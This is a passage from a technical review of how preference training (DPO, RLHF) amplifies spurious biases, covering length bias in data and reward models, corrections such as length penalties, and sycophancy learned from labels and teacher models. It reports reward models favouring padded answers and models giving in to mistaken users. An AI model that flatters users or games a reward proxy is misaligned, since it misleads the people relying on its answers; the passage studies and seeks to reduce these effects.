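Planted cues usually have far fewer counterexamples than natural ones. The safe response had fewer diamonds in only 2.5 per cent of the emoji pairs, and the planted format pairs had no counterexamples. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, lists appear in 34.5 per cent of winners and 27.9 per cent of losers. A strong response to a planted cue is therefore little evidence of how strongly a model will respond to a natural one.

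Cues that occur naturally in the training data can still produce large biases. When Zhang and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's formatted responses and added no planted pairs, their reward model preferred bold versions 89 per cent of the time and list versions 92.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are higher than any they obtained by planting pairs.

Zephyr, a language model trained with DPO on a version of the same dataset, behaved quite differently from the reward model. Its implicit reward was higher for the bold version only 37.5 per cent of the time, although winners in the dataset use bold text slightly more often than losers. It was higher for the version with exclamation marks 72 per cent of the time, although winners use them slightly less often. This fits the linear theory, in which the weight on a feature depends on how the difference between winners and losers in that feature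 compares with the difference that the winners' quality predicts. But Zephyr also started from a different model, which could explain some of the contrast.

There is little evidence on larger models. The hotel and emoji tasks, which directly measure reliance on a planted cue, used DPO models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The larger one relied more on the irrelevant hotel details, but it came from a different model family and the researchers trained it only once. Shuieh and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters but measured only accuracy, and their DPO results show no clear trend with size. On the "no answer" dataset, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6.3 points for the 8-billion one, while the smallest model's accuracy barely changed. On the dataset with a three-word vocabulary, the largest model lost the most accuracy.

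## Evidence on length: preference data, reward models and trained models

Longer responses win more often than shorter ones in most preference datasets, even when nobody has deliberately built that pattern into the data. Researchers have also found the effect in reward models and in the answers that trained models write.

### How much longer winners are

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer response wins in three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to be unhelpful when writing one of the responses. The pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where the response from the larger of two models always wins, vary far more.

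| Preference pairs | Winner is longer |
|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% |
| Stack | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B against 9B | 87.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B against 1B | 43.8% |

Preferred responses can be only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 79.6 tokens for preferred responses and 75.7 for rejected ones in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), and 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Larger differences in length predict the preferred response better. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, a response with at least one and a half times as many words as its rival was preferred about 73 per cent of the time, according to *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026).

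A raw gap does not show how much of this length people want, because better responses may tend to be longer. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone cannot determine this. In their model, each annotator adds a personal bonus for length to a response's real quality. The labels show how these bonuses differ between annotators. But if every bonus rose by the same amount and the real value of length fell by that amount, every label would be exactly as likely as before, so the labels can reveal only the combined effect of the bonuses and the real value.

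### Reward models and exaggerated responses

One way to avoid this problem is to rewrite a response so that it has more of one feature, then ask both people and models which version they prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had a language model rewrite a response to each to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so both responses in the final pair were rewrites and the rewriting itself gave neither an advantage. Three people judged each pair.

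The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60 per cent of cases. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated weakly and negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

Results varied widely between features. Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, but so did people, so this figure is not evidence that the models acquired a bias against human wishes. The reward models chose the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. They disagreed with the human majority most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. Language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred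 the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Two features of the experiment make the length result harder to interpret. First, a majority of three votes is noisy when people are nearly indifferent, so even an unbiased model would often disagree with it. Second, the rewrites change more than length. In the paper's example, the wordy version of a sentence about exercise also mentions jogging, half an hour a day and cortisol, and uses more technical vocabulary, so a reader might like the detail but dislike the prose.

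The training data contain a possible cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, it won 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not retrain a model without these imbalances, so the link is plausible but untested. They did train on new pairs meant to counter the imbalances. For pairs in which neither response had a given feature, GPT-4o rewrote the losing response to exaggerate that feature, and the new version was labelled as the loser against the original winner. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points, and on structure it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, because training now penalised a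 feature that people wanted.

Earlier work suggests how a modest imbalance in the labels becomes a strong preference. When Singhal and colleagues had reward models score eight answers to the same question, scores and lengths had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. They also tracked the models' confidence on each training pair, which stayed near zero throughout training for most pairs. The confident predictions closely followed length, including most of the wrong ones. The reward models had learned little from most pairs, and length was the easiest thing to learn from the rest.

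### From a four-token gap to doubled answers

Singhal and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models with PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Gains within the groups accounted for 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

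They also replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. The judges' preference for longer answers cannot fully explain these results, because the length-only model averaged only 118 tokens on WebGPT, while picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty steered the model towards more descriptive answers, since padding and repetition would have moved it further from the starting model.

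Park and colleagues found the same growth under DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH data and the Reddit summaries. The model's answers became about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ made them longer still. With $\beta = 0.1$ on HH, most of the growth happened in the first tenth of a pass through the data.

It may seem odd that a gap of four tokens could double the length of an answer, but the mathematics of DPO allows it. Suppose response lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 80 tokens, which is roughly right for HH, where the standard deviation is close to the mean. Suppose also that judges add a reward of $w = 0.000625$ per token. A response that is 100 tokens longer than an equally good rival then wins only 51.6 per cent of the time, and if the two lengths in a pair are independent, winners are about 4 tokens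 longer on average, much as in the real data. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{w|y|/\beta}$, where $|y|$ is its length, and the new average length is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{80} - \frac{w}{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the average length is 89 tokens, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 160. With $\beta = 0.05$ the average has no finite value, because the reward for each further token outweighs the reference policy's tendency to stop. The calculation assumes the whole gap comes from a preference for length and ignores how training proceeds, but it shows that a bias too small to notice in any single comparison can double the length of a model's answers.

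Answers from more recent models also get longer, though by less. Ferrara and colleagues trained two models with DPO on MultiPref. Answers from Qwen2.5 0.5B grew from 289 to 385 tokens (33 per cent), and those from Llama 3.1 8B grew from 310 to 378 (22 per cent). MultiPref's annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO changed the share of formatted answers by no more than the variation between runs. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore does not determine how much training changes the model's behaviour.

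### A sum over tokens

DPO has another possible source of length bias, which lies in the loss and not in the labels. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the winner by 0.02, which makes each token about 2 per cent more likely, and leaves the loser's log-probabilities unchanged. The total gain is 2 for a 100-token winner and 6 for a 300-token winner. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margins are 0.2 and 0.6, which imply preferences of 55 and 65 per cent for the winner. The shorter winner would need a gain of 0.06 per token to reach the same margin as the longer one.

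Long responses therefore move the margin more for the same change per token. This applies to losers as well as winners, so it does not by itself create a preference for length. Lowering the log-probability of each token in a 300-token loser by 0.02 also adds 0.6 to the margin. Training on a long winner makes stopping less likely at each of the hundreds of places where the answer could have ended, and training on a long loser has the opposite effect. If long responses win and lose equally often, the two effects roughly cancel.

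When winners are usually longer, the model can increase the summed margin without learning to distinguish good text from bad. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 300-token winner then gains a margin of $0.1 \times 0.02 \times 200 = 0.4$ over a 100-token loser, an implied preference of 60 per cent. If training instead lowers every token's log-probability by the same amount, the margin shifts against the longer response. So the sum can amplify a length imbalance in the data, but its effect depends on whether the probabilities rise or fall.

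Summing over tokens also makes one of Park and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. Length explained little of the variance in implicit reward on responses from the dataset, but 30 to 46 per cent on answers the trained model wrote. They conclude that the model exploits length outside its training distribution. But when the trained model writes the text, the expected log-ratio of each next token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the model has no preference for length.

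It is unclear how much the sum matters in practice. The paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, attributes verbosity to the sum. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) disputes this because its own method keeps the sum without producing unusually long answers. However, that method also trains on a third, "gold" response to each prompt, which could be keeping its answers short.

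### Corrections and what they change

Developers can correct for length in the margin, in the way the loss counts tokens, or in the choice of pairs. Park and colleagues chose the margin. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation, which gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

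The plus sign before $\alpha|y_w|$ produces a length penalty because the extra term accounts for part of the label in advance. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the winner is 100 tokens longer, the term adds 1 to the margin, so training starts with a predicted preference of 73 per cent for the winner. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, and the model learns more from the pair.

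With this penalty, Park and colleagues' models wrote answers much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned model. With GPT-4 as the judge, these models won nearly 20 per cent more often on HH and nearly 15 per cent more often on the summaries than ordinary DPO models of the same average length, which needed a larger $\beta$ to stay that short. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the same penalty in each round of iterative training.

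The developer has to choose $\alpha$, because the data do not determine it. In the log-linear theory, the penalty subtracts $\alpha$ from the weight the implicit reward would otherwise put on length. If judges give length a weight of 0.1, then $\alpha = 0.1$ removes that weight and $\alpha = 0.2$ makes it −0.1. Ferrara and colleagues found that a published setting of 0.02 cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO, and used 0.005 instead. Their method, BA-DPO, learns the size of a similar term during training. But by their theorem, the labels do not determine the value it learns, so a developer still has to decide how long answers should be.

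*Tulu 3* used length normalisation, which divides the sum over a response's tokens by the response's length, so an average gain of 0.02 per token counts the same over 100 tokens as over 300. This changes the scale of $\beta$. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a run on OLMo 2 data with a normalised loss and $\beta = 5$. At that setting, each token in a 50-token response has the same influence as under ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, while each token in a 500-token response has a tenth of that influence.

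A normalised loss no longer corresponds exactly to RLHF, because the term in $Z(x)$ does not cancel when the two lengths differ. Normalisation also doesn't change the labels, so if winners are longer because annotators like length, a model trained with a normalised loss can still learn to write long responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* used a normalised loss throughout, so the sum over tokens is unlikely to explain why its single-pair data produced worse models.

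Other methods change which tokens count or how much they count. SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), samples tokens from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. In the earlier example, a 300-token winner paired with a 100-token loser would contribute 2 instead of 6. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the weight of the longer response's extra tokens and reports answers 7.8 to 37.9 per cent shorter than with DPO.

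Ferrara and colleagues compared several corrections on MultiPref. They measured length and how accurately the implicit reward predicts annotators' choices, comparing pairs in which one response is much longer with pairs in which the lengths are similar. Much higher accuracy on the first group suggests that the model uses length to predict the choices.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B: tokens | Qwen 0.5B: accuracy difference | Llama 8B: tokens | Llama 8B: accuracy difference |
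|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 points | 378 | 9.5 points |
| Length penalty | 311 | −4.0 points | 317 | −3.8 points |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 points | 383 | 6.1 points |
| BA-DPO, one shared term | 341 | 1.9 points | 344 | 3.4 points |

SamPO did not shorten answers, and it made the smaller model's answers longer. This is evidence that the labels, rather than the sum over tokens, caused most of the growth in length on this dataset. The negative differences under the length penalty do not establish the reversed bias that Ferrara and colleagues infer from them, in which the model prefers shorter responses. Annotators chose the much longer response 73 per cent of the time, so a model that consistently preferred the shorter one would be wrong on most of those pairs, and the difference would be far larger than 4 points. A difference of zero may not be the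 right target either, since pairs with a much longer response may also have a clearer winner.

Length penalties may also be less effective when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added Park and colleagues' length term to iterative DPO, and separately subtracted a length penalty from the reward used to label each new batch. Each method shortened answers only a little.

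### Pairs with similar lengths

A developer can instead change the data rather than the loss. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at every length difference, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD, so balancing does not guarantee an unbiased reward model. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop is expected, because length helps to predict the test labels. Balancing also reduced the amount of training data.

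Adding pairs worked better than removing them. When Singhal and colleagues paired each losing response with a winning response to a different question and labelled the relevant one as the winner, the correlation on WebGPT halved to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) generates pairs for a similar purpose, to separate the quality of a response's content from its verbosity.

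Ettinger and colleagues limited the length gap between the two responses in each preference pair when they selected data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which is meant to answer quickly in ordinary chats. They report that this shortened answers and lowered benchmark scores after DPO, but led to a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed.

Large length gaps within preference pairs may be unhelpful even when a developer wants longer answers. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) always labels the longer chain of reasoning as the winner, to teach a model to reason for longer. Of three sets of 1,000 pairs, the one with the smallest length gaps gave the best results overall.

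If a reward model chooses or labels the pairs, its own length bias also needs correcting. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the reward model's training data by length and adds a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. Such a penalty treats an increase from 50 to 150 words the same as one from 950 to 1,050. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve to the relation between length and reward. The pairs its reward model labels for DPO have a smaller length gap than those from other methods.

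### When the longer answer is better

All these methods face the objection that length often reflects real quality. An explanation for a beginner needs more words than a date, so a correction that treats every extra word as padding will make some answers worse. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT with reward models built on Vicuna 7B. On pairs where the longer response won, which they call "length-sensitive", balancing the data raised the error rate from 19 to 44 per cent. Odin, a method that splits the reward into a quality score and a length score and discards the length score, raised the error rate to 45 per cent.

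The division makes this result look worse than it is because it is based on which response won rather than on what the question needed. Any model that relies less on length will therefore make more errors where the longer response won and fewer where it lost. A fairer test is whether a model chooses the longer response more often when that response won than when it lost. The table converts the paper's error rates into that form.

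| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Chooses longer response when it won | Chooses longer response when it lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 16.4 points |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 37.2% | 18.5 points |
| Odin | 57.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% | 15.9 points |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 69.5% | 46.6% | 23.0 points |

By this measure, balancing and Odin left the reward model about as good as before at telling when the longer response should win. Accuracy fell mainly because the model no longer benefited from longer responses usually winning. The last row is Bu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts how much length counts according to the prompt. It was the most accurate and the best at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

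The drawbacks are clearer in the language models trained against these reward models. The model trained with balanced data wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 for the model trained with the uncorrected reward. GPT-4o preferred the balanced-data model's answers 25 per cent of the time and the uncorrected model's 45 per cent. Nearly all of this deficit came from the length-sensitive questions, where the balanced-data model lost by 56 to 20. The model trained with prompt-dependent length wrote 228 tokens on average and beat the uncorrected model by 37 to 28. GPT-4o may favour long answers, but that would not explain why it preferred the 228-token answers to the 261-token ones.

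So the objection is right about corrections that push every answer towards the same length, but it is a weaker defence of the models' preference for longer answers. If they favoured length only as a sign of useful content, making a response wordier without improving it should not raise its score, yet Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models scored the wordier version higher more often than not. A correction can also shorten answers while targeting the wrong thing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a length penalty that shortened a model's answers but made it overconfident.

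Shorter answers are not necessarily worse. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues' reward model kept an accuracy of 62 per cent after length balancing, and PPO training against it cut the language model's average answer from 203 tokens to 148. Ordinary PPO produced answers averaging 257 tokens, and simulated judges preferred the shorter answers to these 57 per cent of the time.

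## Evidence on sycophancy: labels, teacher models and deployed systems

Agreement is harder to study than length because agreeing with the user is often right. Researchers have to know whether the user is correct before they can count agreement as a failure.

A model might learn sycophancy from the people or models that label preference pairs, or from the models that write the responses. It might also be sycophantic before preference training begins.

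### Agreement in the labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. To see whether human feedback rewards this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. They fitted a logistic regression, much like the log-linear reward model in the theory, to predict the annotator's choice from those comparisons. It predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

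Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness. But GPT-4 can probably detect agreement more reliably than it can check facts, so some of the weight on agreement may reflect accuracy it did not detect.

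Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but the bare corrections gave no explanation, so a preference for detail could account for much of this. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic responses were unusually convincing, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

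Later work suggests that annotators' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much responses endorsed users' claims in three datasets of human choices. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which the responses were equally agreeable.

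| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | More agreeable response wins, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the preference for agreeable responses appears where agreement is appropriate. When users made correct factual claims, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one about 14 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, this gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters therefore reward some sycophancy, but this is not true of human feedback in general.

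Even if labels reward agreement only when it is appropriate, a model that judges truth poorly may learn to use agreement as a substitute for truth, as it may with length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

Many DPO datasets take their labels from a language model, so the instructions given to that model matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenged the user's position. The researchers paired each rubric with one favouring the opposite value and used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent under the original rubrics and 36.9 per cent under the opposites. The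 team had chosen values likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

### When optimisation increases sycophancy

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on what a model writes, as it does with length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that endorse it and those that do not.

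Their starting point is the optimal RLHF policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with the user, and $p^\star$ the probability after training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the average over its other responses. Then

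$$\frac{p^\star}{1-p^\star} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The paper gives this result as a difference in probabilities, but the odds are easier to work with. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$, that is, when agreeing responses are over-represented among high-reward responses.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with mistaken bakers 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing responses all have a reward 0.1 higher than the others. An agreeing response would beat a non-agreeing one in only 52.5 per cent of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, $m_1/m_0$ is $e$, or about 2.7, and agreement rises to 54 per cent. If agreeing responses instead had a reward 0.1 lower, agreement would fall to 14 per cent. The result also depends on the starting rate, as a reference policy that agrees 1 per cent of the time would reach only 2.7 per cent.

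Because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of an exponential, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while one correction in ten has a reward of 3 and the other corrections have 0. With $\beta = 2$, $m_1$ is 1.65 and $m_0$ is 1.35, so training increases agreement. With $\beta = 0.5$, the averages are 7.4 and 41, so training reduces it. When $\beta$ is large and the policy moves only slightly, training increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

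Shapira and colleagues then trace this reward gap to the labels. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects, can create it. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds over mixed pairs, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability that an annotator chooses the agreeing response. If the labels don't fit the model exactly, a large enough bias towards agreement still guarantees a positive gap.

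The learned reward can favour corrections even when agreeing responses win most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other one is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours corrections.

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is therefore stronger when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture. But that dataset differs from the others in many other ways, and nobody varied this factor alone.

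### Tests on reward models and a proposed penalty

To see how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with open reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so correction scored higher on most prompts.

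These percentages are only rough estimates of a bias towards agreement. The researchers used different system prompts to produce the two kinds of response, so the responses may also differ in tone or length. In some of their prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so a preference for agreement would not be sycophantic.

The next experiment used best-of-n sampling on a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This shows that the measured gap carries over to another model's responses, though the direction of the changes is unsurprising because the same reward model selected the responses. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before.

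The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the baker example $\lambda$ is 0.1, which keeps agreement at 30 per cent. The penalised policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy. The penalty does not remove sycophancy already present in the reference policy, and it needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty.

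Much of this theory carries over to DPO, which aims for the same optimal policy. A bias in mixed pairs changes a DPO model's behaviour in the same way if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent the reward they imply, and training gets close to its population optimum. The pairs also need to resemble what the model itself would write, which is less certain when other models wrote them. The experiments do not test DPO.

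The penalty could enter DPO the same way as the length penalty. If $A$ is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, the same derivation adds $\lambda A(x,y_w) - \lambda A(x,y_l)$ to the margin for prompts with a false belief. This would affect only mixed pairs, so it would do little about sycophancy that comes from pairs with no visible disagreement about a user's belief.

### Sycophancy from the models that write the pairs

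Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this kind of sycophancy in the training of Olmo 3. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. A user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

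For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate was 12.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6 per cent after DPO and 33.0 per cent after the final reinforcement learning. In about half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on only the Qwen3 pairs raised the rate to 38.1 per cent, and training on only the GPT-4.1-judged pairs raised it to 21.1 per cent.

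Blank and colleagues suspected that the students were learning the difference in sycophancy between the two teachers. They regenerated the single-pair responses with other pairs of teachers and trained 15 new students. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$, correlation coefficient $\rho = 0.83$), where $s_C$ is the rate of the teacher that wrote the winning responses and $s_R$ is the rate of the teacher that wrote the losing ones.

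There is a good reason to use a ratio. Suppose model $C$ writes every winner and model $R$ every loser. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the winner is

$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1 \mid x)}{p_R(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2 \mid x)}{p_R(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities for a response. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose utility is the log-ratio of the teachers' probabilities. DPO therefore rewards whatever the winning teacher does more often than the losing one, regardless of quality. The derivation applies to the prompts in the training data, though, and few of those contain a challenge from a user. It does not explain why the students' behaviour also changes under challenge.

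The table shows some of the results. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5 per cent.

| Wrote the winners | Wrote the losers | Teachers' sycophancy rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
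| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |

The top two rows are the strongest evidence that the contrast between winners and losers causes the change, because the two students were trained on the same prompts and responses and only the labels differed. In the linearised theory, swapping every label reverses the sign of all the learned weights. The two students' sycophancy moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, although the student with swapped labels also became much worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

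It is less clear whether the teachers' sycophancy or their size matters, because larger models in the study are often more sycophantic. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student's sycophancy tracked the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. With Qwen3 14B and 4B, it tracked size instead. The overall correlation also depends heavily on the six pairs that include Qwen3 0.6B, which hardly ever changed its answer. Across the other ten pairs, the log-ratio explains only about a fifth of the variation, and whether the larger model wrote the winners explains more.

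Students may instead be learning something else that larger models do better, such as following instructions. Several of the challenges order the model to correct itself, and a model that follows instructions closely might give a new answer to comply.

### Pairs that look neutral

The training data contain almost no examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user. Only 4 per cent of the Olmo 3 pairs are conversations with more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The preferred response did not give in to a mistaken user in any of those 11.

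Winners are also no more likely than losers to agree with users in general. A language model that judged every pair found agreement in 5.9 per cent of winners and 6.4 per cent of losers. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response won 10.6 per cent of the time. These labels should reduce sycophancy by the standard of Shapira and colleagues' mixed pairs.

Two attempts to find a subset of pairs responsible for the sycophancy also failed. The researchers first measured how DPO changed the model's internal activations, and looked for pairs whose winner and loser differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked for another unwanted behaviour. They then selected the 25,000 pairs for which a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure most increased the winner's likelihood relative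 to the loser's. Training on these made the student little or no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

The effect grew with more data of the same kind. Students trained on 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 of the single-pair comparisons had rates of 14.3, 27.3 and 33.0 per cent, respectively. However, each student saw each pair once, so larger datasets also meant longer training.

This differs from the mean spurious bias a developer would normally look for. Visible agreement is slightly less common among winners, so its average lead is close to zero. But when one model writes every winner, its responses can have a small average lead in many features that no reader would connect with agreement. If a student model uses some of the same internal features when a user challenges it, rewarding them could change how often it gives in. The bias would then still be a mean bias, but in features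 that nobody measured. Blank and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly because they never changed one feature while holding the rest of a response fixed.

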